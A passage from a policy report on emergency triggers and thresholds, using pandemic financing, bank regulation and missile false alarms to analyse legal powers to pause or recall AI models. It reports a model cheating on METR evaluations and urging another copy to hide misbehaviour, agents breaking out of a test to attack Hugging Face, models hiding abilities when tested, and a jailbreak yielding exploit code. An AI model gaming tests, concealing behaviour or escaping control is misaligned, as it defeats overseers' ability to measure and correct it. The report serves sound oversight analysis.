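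The Centre for Disaster Protection evaluated the cash transfers with help from the University of Oxford, the UN's humanitarian office and WFP itself, using data from more than 9,000 households. Families who got the money were 36 percent less likely to go a day without eating during the flood. This is good evidence that the cash helped, but weaker evidence about how much the timing mattered, because the people who got help 100 days late in 2019 went through a different flood. The Center for Global Development says only that the early cash "likely" had a much greater impact than a traditional response.

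Several things made the Bangladesh design faster than the PEF. The money was already in a UN fund, so nobody had to convince investors that the danger was real. The agencies had a list of vulnerable households and knew what to send them. A false alarm would also have done little harm, since $53 is still useful to a poor family if the river stays low. And because Bangladesh floods every year, the analysts were able to check their thresholds against past floods and revise them, which isn't possible for a new virus with no past outbreaks.

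The two-step trigger seems the easiest part of the Bangladesh plan to copy elsewhere. An uncertain forecast was enough to start cheap preparations, and the agencies needed better evidence only for the next step. The PEF made a single decision and required nearly all the evidence before it paid any insurance money. OpenAI's early tightening of controls on Astra was closer to the Bangladesh plan.

### The funds that followed

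The World Bank dropped its plan for a second bond sale, and a spokesperson told the Financial Times there were "no plans for a PEF 2.0", according to the Bretton Woods Project's *World Bank abandons pandemic bond instrument after disastrous Covid-19 response*. The insurance ended when the bonds matured on 15 July 2020, and the facility closed on 30 April 2021. Clarke complained at the time that its replacement, the Health Emergency Preparedness and Response Multi-Donor Fund, was smaller and less ambitious.

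In June 2022 the World Bank's directors approved what became the Pandemic Fund. It pays for prevention and preparedness as well as response, whereas the Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility (PEF) could give money only to countries that already had an outbreak. By early 2025 the fund had raised $1.85 billion, according to Tacheva and colleagues. That is more than four times the PEF's maximum insurance cover, but the World Bank and WHO estimated that international funding for pandemic preparedness fell short by $10.5 billion a year.

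The Pandemic Fund and a newer $500 million fund at Gavi, the international vaccine alliance, rely mainly on WHO's declaration of an international health emergency instead of parametric triggers. A board or committee then decides whether to pay. This avoids the PEF's worst delays and lets the funds respond to a disease nobody listed in advance. But the declaration is a judgement by experts under political pressure, and Madhav and colleagues cite research that found WHO's advisers had applied the criteria inconsistently. Countries also can't predict what a committee will decide.

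The Pandemic Fund's *Emergency Financing Procedures* (2025) set a deadline for each step. The board meets within three weeks of a declaration. If it activates the procedures, the fund briefs those running the affected projects within a week, and they have two weeks to ask for changes. The fund aims to decide on major changes, such as adding new work to deal with the emergency, within another two weeks, which makes eight weeks in all. WHO declared an emergency over COVID-19 on 30 January 2020, so under these rules the decisions would have come by 26 March, a month before the PEF allocated its money. But most of the money would have come out of grants the countries already had. A country with no project under way and no proposal before the board could not have used the procedures.

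## How thresholds are set and how triggers misfire

The Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility (PEF) missed an Ebola epidemic because its conditions were too strict, and its 12-week wait was one reason its money came late for COVID-19. Looser conditions would have released money sooner, but also for outbreaks that were about to end on their own. Anyone who sets a threshold has to weigh missed or late responses against unnecessary ones, based on how much harm each does.

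### When a false alarm is worth risking

Let p be the probability that the danger is real. C is the cost of a false alarm, and B is the net loss avoided by acting when the danger is real, after subtracting the cost of the action itself. Compared with doing nothing, acting gains pB on average and loses (1 − p)C. It is therefore worth acting when pB > (1 − p)C, which is the same as

p > C/(C + B).

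Suppose a two-week pause costs a developer $20 million and, if the danger is real, prevents $400 million of damage. The pause is then worthwhile if the probability of danger is above 20/400, or 5 percent. If the developer would have to pay for only a tenth of the damage, the pause would save it at most $40 million, so its own threshold is 20/40, or 50 percent. It could estimate the danger honestly and still wait far too long for everyone else's good. That is an argument for letting someone else set the threshold, or for making the developer liable for all of the damage.

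Officials rarely reason this way in an emergency. *The 2009 Influenza Pandemic* (Hine 2010), an independent review for the UK's health ministers, describes a tendency to assume the worst case and fund the response accordingly. Hine wanted ministers to choose consciously between that approach and planning for the most likely outcome, then changing course if events require it. The formula follows neither approach, because an unlikely danger can still be worth acting on, and a terrible one can be too improbable to justify an expensive response.

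Nobody has good figures for p or B when the danger is new, but the formula still helps people check one another's positions. Someone who would pause a model only if danger were more likely than not is in effect claiming that an unnecessary pause is as bad as a missed disaster, which few people would defend if they had to write it down.

### Why most alarms can be false

A good test can produce mostly false alarms if the danger it looks for is rare. Suppose the danger is real in 1 percent of cases. The test detects 90 percent of real dangers and gives a false alarm in 5 percent of harmless cases. In 10,000 cases, the results are:

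| | Danger is real | No danger | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| No alarm | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |

Only 90 of the 585 alarms are real, or about 15 percent. People tend to expect about 90 percent because they overlook how many cases are harmless.

The alarms are still useful. An alarm raises the probability of danger from 1 percent to 15 percent, and the absence of one lowers it to about 0.1 percent. In the example of the two-week pause, the threshold was 5 percent, so society would want the developer to pause at every alarm, even though 85 percent of the pauses would be unnecessary. Staff who saw mostly unnecessary pauses might well conclude that the threshold was wrong.

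Reducing false alarms helps much more here than detecting more real dangers. A perfect detection rate would raise the share of alarms that are real only from 15 to 17 percent. If false alarms fell from 5 percent of harmless cases to 1 percent, the share would rise to 48 percent.

### Starting with cheap steps

A cheap action has a low threshold because C is in the numerator. Suppose cutting a group of AI agents off from the internet for a day costs $500,000 if the alarm is false and prevents $50 million of damage if it is real. The threshold is then about 1 percent. Withdrawing the model from all customers for a month might cost $300 million if the alarm is false and prevent a further $1 billion of damage if it is real, which gives a threshold of 30 percent.

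If an alarm has a 15 percent chance of being real, the developer should cut off the agents but not withdraw the model. It then has a day to investigate. If it finds a second sign of danger that raises the probability to 40 percent, it should withdraw the model too. If it finds a harmless explanation, it can reconnect the agents.

Reversibility limits C, the loss from acting on a false alarm. A mistaken pause stops adding to that loss once somebody ends it, but a developer that waits too long can't recover the warning time it lost. The step must also have a real benefit, B. OpenAI's patching of its package server in July 2026 took little effort, but it didn't keep the agents off the internet. An easy step that doesn't stop the danger can do harm if people relax after taking it.

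### A disputed measurement

The test behind a threshold can itself be unreliable. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task, measured by how long a person would need, that the model completes in 50% of attempts. It got three very different answers because the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic agent software. In one case, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to find out what a task's secret tests contained. In another, it extracted source code that showed the expected answer.

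Suppose a rule required stronger safeguards at a time horizon of 40 hours. Whether the trigger fires depends on how METR scores the cheating:

| Attempts with cheating count as | Estimate | 95 percent confidence interval | 40-hour trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Silent |
| Nothing, because METR discards them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Fires |
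| Successes | Over 270 hours | Not given | Fires |

Each method has drawbacks. When a model cheats on a task, the result doesn't show whether it could have done the task without cheating, and finding a flaw in the test also takes some skill. Discarding these attempts left METR without data for several of the most informative long tasks. The usual method, which counts cheating as failure, makes a safety trigger less likely to fire the more a model cheats, because cheating lowers its score.

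METR did not consider any of the figures a robust measurement. It concluded from the model's other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond the best existing models and did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. That may well be right, but it is an expert judgement, which a numerical trigger is supposed to replace. The experts were also not fully independent, because OpenAI had the right to review the text before publication. METR reports that this did not change its conclusions, but it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

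Part of the trouble is that 40 hours is longer than METR's tests can measure. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the tasks take people between a few minutes and a day, so any longer estimate is an extrapolation. The nuclear industry requires a threshold to lie within the range of its gauge, a rule that would have excluded this trigger. When METR evaluated an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it estimated 2 hours 42 minutes and the whole interval lay below six hours, so the result was clearly under a 40-hour trigger.

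A better rule would state in advance how to score cheating and which end of the interval counts. If the rule used the upper end, GPT-5.6 Sol would have reached 40 hours even by METR's usual method. The rule could also treat a failed measurement as a reason for the safeguards, as nuclear plant staff may assume the worst about a barrier they can't check. A developer would then want its model to be measurable, because a model that cheated too much to be scored would trigger the safeguards anyway.

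### A reading that comes too late

Prompt Corrective Action, a trigger used by US bank regulators, has a different fault. Congress created it in 1991 after regulators reacted too slowly to a wave of bank failures. It sorts banks into five categories by their capital, which is roughly what a bank would have left after paying everyone it owes. A bank becomes undercapitalized if, for example, its capital falls below 8 percent of its risk-weighted assets, and it then has to produce a plan to restore the capital. If its tangible equity falls to 2 percent of total assets, regulators generally have to close it within 90 days. Congress wanted regulators to act while a bank could still cover its depositors, so that the federal deposit insurance fund would not have to.

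The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, examined how this worked in the financial crisis. GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011) covers January 2006 to September 2010, when 569 banks fell below the trigger:

| What happened by September 2010 | Banks |
|---|---|
| Triggered, then failed | 270 |
| Triggered, still undercapitalized or on the official list of problem banks | 223 |
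| Triggered, then dissolved with little or no loss to the fund | 46 |
| Triggered, then recovered | 30 |
| Failed without triggering | 25 |

There were few false alarms, since only 30 banks had clearly recovered by the end. Twenty-five banks failed without ever triggering, about 8 percent of all failures. But all 270 banks that triggered and then failed caused losses to the insurance fund. Their median loss was 27.7 percent of assets, compared with 29.1 percent for the banks that failed without triggering. After adjusting for the banks' condition, GAO found that the trigger might have reduced losses by 1 to 3 percentage points, but the difference could be due to chance.

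The trigger identified the right banks, but too late to help much. Capital falls only after loans have gone bad and the bank has recorded the losses in its accounts. At banks that would later fail, problem loans were already 2.2 percent of assets in the third quarter of 2007, compared with 0.8 percent at similar healthy banks. Nearly half of the banks that failed did so within two quarters of becoming undercapitalized.

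Of 252 failed banks whose records GAO checked, 82.5 percent had been on a regulators' watch list within two years of failure, for a median of 631 days. But being on the list did not require anyone to act, and regulators often did nothing or acted only in the last days before failure. GAO also built a model that used loan quality, earnings and other early signs. In early 2008, it estimated an average 20 percent chance of failing within a year for the banks that would fail without setting off the trigger, compared with 3 percent for healthy ones. By the threshold formula, intervening at 20 percent is worthwhile if B is more than four times C.

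Even so, regulators told GAO that the capital trigger helped state officials close insolvent banks despite political pressure to wait, and that the 90 days gave buyers time to inspect a bank, which led to higher bids. They also argued that the trigger was not designed for a crash as fast as the one in 2008.

GAO recommended in 2011 that bank regulators consider triggers based on something other than capital. Regulators considered such triggers but added none, even in calmer times. In March 2023, Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank failed, at an estimated cost to the deposit insurance fund of $22.5 billion. GAO found that both had strong capital measures in 2022. But they had grown by 198 and 134 percent, respectively, between 2019 and 2021, compared with a median of 33 percent for comparable banks, according to GAO's *Bank Supervision* (2024). Supervisors had raised concerns for years.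 GAO's *Bank Regulation*, a preliminary review of the two failures, reports that the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco began working on an enforcement action against Silicon Valley Bank in August 2022 and had not finished it when the bank collapsed.

Harm from AI could easily become the same kind of lagging indicator. None of the alerts that OpenAI's staff saw on their own network before the agents attacked Hugging Face would have triggered a rule based on confirmed damage or a certain number of reported incidents. Those alerts were closer to a watch list, and OpenAI's procedure at the time did not require anyone to stop the run.

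### A trigger tied to the wrong quantity

On 11 June 2009, WHO declared an influenza pandemic by raising its alert to Phase 6, the highest level. Phase 6 required the new H1N1 virus, known as swine flu, to be spreading in communities in at least two regions of the world, regardless of how ill people became. WHO's flu chief explained this to journalists just before the declaration, but one of the organisation's web pages had described pandemics as causing "enormous numbers of deaths and illness".

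According to *The handling of the H1N1 pandemic* (Flynn, 2010), a report for the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly, several European governments had "sleeping contracts" with vaccine manufacturers that took effect when WHO declared a pandemic. Planners had been thinking of the H5N1 bird flu, which killed about 60 percent of its confirmed human cases. A virus that deadly would have caused mass death if it spread widely, so spread alone would have been a good enough trigger. H1N1 spread as planners had feared, but most patients didn't need hospital care.

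The UK had planned to buy up to 132 million doses, enough for two per person. One dose turned out to be enough for most people, and by the time vaccine was plentiful, public concern had faded in some countries. The Independent's *Swine flu outbreak cost UK £1.2bn* reports that in England, people in priority groups received about 4.88 million doses and just over 20 million were left over. Hine's review found that neither of the UK's advance agreements contained a break clause, which would have let the government cancel later deliveries. According to CIDRAP's *UK pandemic review cites lessons learned for future planning*, one supplier, Baxter, did agree to such a clause, but GlaxoSmithKline did not. Williams writes in the magazine Public Finance that the GlaxoSmithKline contract forced taxpayers to buy more than they needed.

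Flynn also suspected that the drug industry had influenced the declaration. He cited experts who believed WHO could declare a pandemic so early only because it had dropped severity from its criteria weeks before. WHO's *Strengthening Response to Pandemics and Other Public-Health Emergencies* (2011), an outside committee's review of the agency's conduct, found no evidence of commercial influence and concluded that WHO had waited until the spread was undeniable. But it blamed WHO for changing its web pages without explanation and for keeping the names of its emergency advisers secret, both of which fed the suspicion.

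Severity was still very uncertain when governments had to order vaccine, which is a reason not to have made the contracts depend on it. In one study of 899 hospital patients in Mexico, 58 became critically ill and 41 percent of those died. Vaccine takes months to make, and the UK could not begin vaccinating until 21 October. If the virus had been as deadly as planners feared, a government that had waited for good data on severity would have had its vaccine much too late. By the threshold formula, ordering was probably right. Hine also judged the preparations good value, because vaccination is cheap relative to the lives it can save.

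The mistake was to let the early reading determine everything that followed. A better contract would have started production when the virus spread and let governments reduce their orders once they knew how severe it was and how many doses each person needed. The UK's Health Protection Agency (HPA) admitted that nobody had developed triggers for stopping a response, which it considered as important as those for starting one.

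Laws on AI can go wrong in the same way if they define a dangerous model by something easy to count. The false alarm of 2009 also reduced confidence in health authorities, a harm that no contract could have limited. PACE's *Handling of the H1N1 pandemic* (2010), the Parliamentary Assembly's resolution based on Flynn's report, criticizes both WHO and national health authorities. Flynn warned in his draft that a loss of confidence in them could prove disastrous if the next pandemic was severe. This harm should also be counted in C, because people who have been through one false alarm may be slower to respond to the next.

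### Missile warnings in 1979 and 1983

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the joint US and Canadian air defence command, showed a large Soviet missile attack. Staff checked the satellites and radars that should have detected the missiles, found nothing, and concluded within minutes that there was no attack. By then, fighter aircraft and the president's airborne command post had taken off, though the president was not aboard. The false alarm occurred because data from a training scenario had got into the live warning system.

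The Soviet Union had a similar scare on 26 September 1983, when a new satellite system reported that the US had launched one missile and then several more. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that it was a false alarm, although he couldn't be certain. He later explained that a real attack was unlikely to begin with so few missiles, and that he didn't trust the new system. Ground radars detected nothing. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had probably caused the false alarm.

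Both alarms are examples of the base-rate problem. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of an attack on a given day is 1 in 100,000 and that a warning system gives a false alarm on 1 day in 1,000. Even if the system never missed a real attack, only about 1 percent of its alarms would be real.

A retaliatory launch has a much higher threshold than that. It can't stop missiles that are already in the air, so B is small compared with C, the harm from starting a nuclear war by mistake, and C/(C + B) is close to 100 percent. Sending up fighters has a far lower threshold because they can land again, though even this carries some risk, since the other side might see the aircraft and take them for the start of an attack. The training data at NORAD are also a reason for AI developers to keep the fake alerts they use in drills out of the system that shuts down real models.

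### When somebody games the trigger

A developer with a release date has a reason to want a low score on a test for dangerous capabilities, whereas the errors that clouds cause in satellite measurements are accidental. Because the developer trains the model and often runs the test, it can also influence the result far more directly than traders do in the magnet effect, when their rush to trade before a market halt helps trigger the halt.

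A developer can keep a model's test score below a threshold without lying. If staff try only simple prompts, the model may look weaker than it would in the hands of a determined user. They might also train the model to refuse questions like those in the test, which lowers its score but leaves the knowledge available to anyone with a good jailbreak. Or they could fix each failure the test finds and rerun the test until the model passes, but the result then mostly measures how well they fixed those particular failures. Economists call the general problem Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good guide once people aim at it.

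Aiming at the measure can be useful. Officials at the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation told GAO that banks often hold more capital than they have to, to stay well clear of the trigger. That helps depositors, because capital absorbs losses whatever the bank's reason for holding it. But a low score on a weapons test protects people only if the model really lacks the ability.

Models can game tests too. METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned about its test environment and showed substantial awareness of its situation. OpenAI had also told METR of incidents in which the model tried to instruct another copy to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. A model that can recognize a test might behave well during it and differently afterwards, or hide an ability. Suppose this conceals half the dangers that testing would otherwise have detected. In the earlier table, detected dangers fall from 90 to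 45 and missed dangers rise from 10 to 55, which is more than half of all real dangers. Only 8 percent of alarms are then real.

METR found some comfort in how openly GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved, reasoning that if OpenAI's monitoring caught the cheating, it would presumably also catch worse tendencies. METR would worry more about a future model that showed far fewer signs of misbehaviour, since it might have learned to hide them. The comfort seems limited, because catching clumsy behaviour is weak evidence that monitoring would catch careful behaviour. But the worry is a serious problem for anyone writing a trigger. A rule that relaxes when the number of incidents falls would reward a model for hiding misbehaviour as well as for behaving better, because the number falls in both cases. METR thinks that distinguishing the two takes deep access to a company's internal systems, which ordinary pre-release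 testing doesn't provide.

### Remedies and the time they take

One remedy is to use several indicators. Suppose three independent tests each have the same 90 percent detection rate and 5 percent false alarm rate as before, and the danger is still real in 1 percent of cases.

| The trigger fires if | Real dangers detected | False alarms among harmless cases | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
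| One particular test is positive | 90% | 5% | 15% |
| Any of the three is positive | 99.9% | 14.3% | 7% |
| At least two are positive | 97.2% | 0.7% | 58% |
| All three are positive | 72.9% | 0.01% | 98% |

Requiring positive results from two out of three tests is better than relying on a single test in every respect except speed, since it means waiting for the second positive result. Requiring all three means waiting for the slowest. If a model's developer needs a day for one test and two months for the others, it could take minor steps after the first positive result and leave major ones until a second test is also positive. But extra indicators can save time if they change early, as loan quality did at the failing banks. Most of the experts GAO surveyed wanted to modify the capital trigger, and adding another indicator was among their three favourite options, though GAO warned that it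 could be hard to implement.

The figures in the table hold only if the tests are independent. METR's three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol were not independent, because they came from the same attempts at the same tasks. Separate laboratory tests may not be independent either, since a model that recognizes one will probably recognize the next. Monitoring a model's ordinary use inside the company is a more independent check, and OpenAI found several of the incidents it reported to METR through such monitoring.

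Graded responses make the first step faster because it requires less evidence, but they can delay the last step if officials feel obliged to go through every level in order. Bank examiners rate banks from 1 (best) to 5, and 65 percent of the failed banks GAO reviewed skipped 3 within a single quarter, typically falling from 2 to 4. A graded plan therefore has to let officials skip levels. Each level should also trigger a new action. The committee that reviewed WHO found that its pandemic scale had more phases than distinct responses, so some phase changes led to little beyond announcements.

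A human reviewer can filter out false alarms that a written condition can't recognize, as Petrov did. Suppose a reviewer correctly dismisses 90 percent of the false alarms in the first table but also wrongly dismisses 10 percent of the real ones. The share of alarms that are real rises from 15 to 62 percent, while the number of misses rises from 10 to 19. People can also act before a trigger is met. The UK had expected to convene its crisis committee when WHO declared Phase 4, but officials met on 26 April 2009 because the news from Mexico already worried them, according to the Civil Contingencies Secretariat, the government's emergency planning unit. WHO raised its alert to Phase 4 the next day.

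The reviewer takes time to confirm, which is why the deadline matters. OpenAI's rule allows at most 30 minutes. In that time, its agents would read about 86 more stored secrets at their average rate on 19 July, which is a real loss but much smaller than the 956 they actually read. Without a deadline, confirmation can take longer than the crisis, as it did at Silicon Valley Bank. Action also has to be the default. After the 2023 failures, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation told its examiners to consider escalating concerns that a bank had left uncorrected, and GAO objected that an examiner could consider this and still do nothing.

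An expiry date ends a response unless somebody renews it, which makes people more willing to start one. Setting the date takes no time at the beginning, but renewals take staff time in the middle of a crisis, and a measure can lapse while the danger is still there. Expiry suits actions whose burden keeps growing, such as vaccine orders or limits on what customers can do with a model, but not the containment of an escaped agent. Break clauses, which let a buyer cancel an order, may also slow delivery, since a manufacturer with limited capacity has good reason to put buyers who can't cancel ahead of those who can. A government might reasonably pay extra for both the right to cancel and prompt delivery.

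Revising thresholds on a schedule doesn't delay the response to an emergency, provided that nobody revises a rule while it is in use. Without a schedule, a known fault can last for decades. Researchers had pointed out the weakness of the capital trigger in the 1990s, and GAO noted that by February 2026 Congress had not acted on GAO's 2024 recommendation to add other triggers. But frequent revision gives developers more chances to weaken a threshold just before a model reaches it. To limit this, stricter thresholds could take effect immediately and looser ones after a delay, perhaps six months, so that a company couldn't use a looser threshold to release a model it had already trained.

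## Legal powers to slow or stop an AI system

A trigger for action on a dangerous AI model achieves little if the developer refuses to act and no official can force it to. By December 2026, the European Union had a legal power written for this purpose. The United States had instead used an export law, and members of Congress and California's governor were promoting several new powers.

### Recalling a model in Europe

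Under Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can request that the provider of a general-purpose model restrict the model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. If the Commission's own evaluation of a model has raised serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, meaning a large-scale risk from the most capable models, the Commission can also request measures to reduce that risk. Since August 2026, it has been able to fine a provider that ignores such a request up to 3 percent of the provider's worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

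If a scientific panel of outside experts suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, Article 90 lets it send a "qualified alert" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The Commission can then demand documents, evaluate the model and, if necessary, use Article 93. But Article 90 does not require it to do so, just as the watch list did not require US regulators to act against weak banks.

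Before the Commission imposes a measure, the AI Office may hold a structured dialogue with the provider, and the Commission can accept the provider's own commitments and make them binding. The provider also normally gets at least 10 working days to state its case. A hazard that doubles every 30 days grows by 38 percent in those two weeks. In an urgent case the Commission can act first and hear the provider afterwards, but it would still need to understand the danger before acting.

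Article 93 also mainly concerns models on the European market. A developer can't recall a model it has never released, so the power may not cover a model that runs only on the developer's own machines, as one of the models in the Hugging Face breach did.

### The export controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5

The US government had no law of this kind in June 2026, when it restricted two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, three days after their release. Both are versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners who use it to defend computer systems.

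| Date (2026) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models |
| 12 June, 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time | The Commerce Department's letter reaches Anthropic, which disables both models worldwide by midnight |
| 23 June | An Anthropic customer sues the government |
| 26 June | Commerce lets a group of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls on both models |
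| 1 July | Anthropic restores access to Fable 5 |

The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before it gave any foreign person access, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Gizmodo reports that the company had less than 90 minutes to comply. As Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains, it had no reliable way to verify users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone worldwide. The shutdown was very fast because the legal power already existed and Anthropic could switch off the models itself.

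Commerce relied on two provisions, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, lets the department set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other, in the export regulations, lets it require a company to get a licence for an item that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Officials can impose this requirement in a private letter to one company, without the public consultation that a new regulation requires. Just Security notes that Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict exports of chips and chip-making equipment to China.

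Using one for an AI model was new, and lawyers doubted that the law allowed it. Anthropic's weights stay on servers it controls, and a user abroad only sends a prompt and gets an answer. The department had said in three opinions, in 2009, 2011 and 2014, that using cloud software remotely was not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under export controls, which suggests that its members thought the power was missing.

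The government could reply that a rival might copy a model's abilities through distillation, which means asking the model a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing because the regulations don't treat giving a foreigner in the United States the runnable version of an ordinary program as an export, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it with much effort. It would be odd to treat access to a model as an export just because someone might copy its abilities.

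The restriction was also broader than its legal basis. The second provision concerns military intelligence in particular countries, but the letter covered foreign nationals of every country, including allies. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported abilities gave Commerce some factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services, but knows of no precedent for a worldwide licence requirement on that ground.

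Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, takes a more favorable view. He considers the authority plausible and thinks it applies best to the model weights, since they are the technology itself. However, a control on the weights alone would have left ordinary users unaffected while restricting Anthropic's foreign researchers, some of whom might have been needed to fix the problem.

Other existing US powers are less suitable. Sanctions law lets the president restrict a wide range of dealings with foreigners, and the Treasury has used it to restrict some cloud services for Russia. But that law exempts "informational materials", which might include a model's answers. A 2019 emergency order on information technology was meant to keep foreign adversaries' products out of the United States, but Commerce wanted to block foreigners' access to an American product.

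The customer that sued, Legion LegalTech, has employees in Canada and argued that Commerce had exceeded its authority. Lifting the controls a week later ended the disruption but didn't settle whether access to a model is an export.

### A dispute over the facts

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities for them and wrote code showing how to exploit one. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, described the result as a working cyber weapon and said that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes a narrow jailbreak that exposed minor flaws. The company argued that applying this standard to everyone would essentially halt all new releases of frontier models.

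Anthropic later reported that every model it tested, including several older and weaker ones, could write the same demonstration. If so, the ban would have prevented very little harm, because an attacker could have switched to another model. In the threshold formula, B (the loss avoided by acting) would be close to zero even though the jailbreak was real. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this conclusion, but it named the models, so others can repeat the test. The government may have had evidence it didn't share, since its letter gave no details of its concern.

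The ban ended through negotiation. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases, but it also blocks harmless coding requests more often. The company also promised officials earlier access to some future models and quicker reports of serious jailbreaks. The government might have got the classifier without shutting down the models. According to Sacks, officials had asked for a fix and been refused, but the exchange was private, so his account is hard for others to check. A law requiring officials to make that first request in writing would at least have created a record of it.

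Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others have since begun drafting a common scale for how serious a jailbreak is. It would score how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack and how easy it is to find. The June dispute was mainly about the first of these. Mayer Brown suggests Commerce could also publish the technical parameters that concern it, so all developers would know the threshold before they reached it.

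Officials don't always need a formal power to slow a release. On the day Commerce partly relaxed the controls, another developer released its new models to a small group of partners first, at the government's request. The company called this a short-term step. A competitor had just lost two products overnight, which must have made the request harder to refuse.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), H.R. 9917, would give the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) a power specific to AI. Representative Ted Lieu's office published a text dated 13 July, ten days before he introduced the bill. That text covers an AI system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices, and if the company offers the system to others, for example as an online service, and earned at least $500 million from it in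 the previous calendar year. Systems offered only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt.

Read literally, the revenue test exempts every new model. Fable 5, for example, came out in June 2026, so it earned nothing in 2025 and DHS could not have covered it until 2027 at the earliest. The drafters may have meant a company's AI revenue in general. DHS could correct this, because the bill would require it to update both definitions within 90 days of enactment and every year after that.

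DHS could issue an order once it had determined that one of four kinds of "covered incident" had occurred:

| Covered incident | Must harm have occurred? |
|---|---|
| The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down | No |
| The system does something unintended that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in damage | Yes |
| The system hides an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism | No |
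| Loss of control: the system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend | No |

The bill's examples of loss of control include a system that changes its own safety restrictions without permission, disobeys instructions in critical infrastructure or gains unauthorized access to its own weights. Three of the four conditions don't require any harm, so the bill avoids the problem with the US capital trigger for banks, which takes effect late.

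But those three conditions are very broad. Suppose a customer asks a coding agent to fix a faulty program, and the agent instead rewrites the test so that the program passes. The agent has met one condition by pursuing a goal nobody intended, and it meets a second if it also hides the change from a monitor. METR caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating in its tests, so similar behaviour in ordinary use is plausible. Because many systems would meet these conditions, they would hardly limit officials, who would in practice decide by their own judgement.

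The conditions may also be too narrow to cover misuse. Lieu cited Mythos 5 and Fable 5 as evidence that the law had fallen behind, according to Anadolu Agency. But a jailbreak that has harmed nobody does not clearly fit any of the four conditions, because the model is doing what its user asked. In that case, the bill would not apply to a model that gives weapons advice until people had died. Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026) describes a power over systems that "can cause catastrophic harm", but the emergency clause requires that an incident has already happened. A credible risk matters only in the part of the bill about the controls companies must maintain.

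The secretary of homeland security, acting through the head of the department's cybersecurity agency, would give the order. The secretary would have to consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence but would not need their consent. The order would have to be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident. It could require the company to suspend certain accounts, end all user access, stop the model from answering requests or shut it down.

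The bill also asks DHS to consider requiring companies to be able to take less drastic steps, such as slowing a model down, disabling one of its abilities, or moving customers who depend on it to an earlier version. DHS would have to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure, because a hospital or power company may rely on the model that the department wants to stop.

A company that received an order would have to carry it out as soon as practicable, preserve the model's weights and records, and warn its users as far as it could. DHS would then verify compliance, if necessary by inspecting the site, and report to Congress. The company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider. The secretary would have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. The order would stay in force during this process. The company could also ask a federal appeals court in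 Washington to review the order within 60 days. The bill sets no deadline for the court and no expiry date for the order.

Defying an order could cost a company up to $20 million a day, compared with $2 million for other violations. For a company that only just meets the revenue test, $20 million is about 15 times its daily revenue from the system. For one with revenue of $50 billion a year, it is about 15 percent of daily revenue, which the company could afford for some time. The EU's maximum fine for a company of that size is $1.5 billion, equal to 75 days of the maximum US penalty. The US attorney general could also ask a court to intervene, which may be the stronger threat to a rich company.

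Broadband Breakfast reported that the bill was still in committee in November, when House Democrats elected Lieu to their fourth-highest post, and that he wanted Congress to pass it before the term ended on 3 January. Otherwise someone will have to reintroduce it.

### Why the Hugging Face breach might not count

Lieu and his Republican co-sponsor, Nathaniel Moran, introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach. But all four kinds of incident that can trigger the emergency power must occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses. OpenAI's agents were taking a structured test when they broke out, so Tom's Hardware concludes that an identical event would not appear to trigger the power. Anadolu Agency likewise treats the breach as a warning about what such systems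 could do, but says it would not necessarily have activated the law.

DHS could argue the opposite. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a "controlled environment", and the agents were no longer in one once they had reached the public internet. On this reading, the exemption covered the test but not the attack. But a company facing the loss of its main product would point out that the bill also exempts "other structured testing", which it doesn't define and which need not involve a controlled environment.

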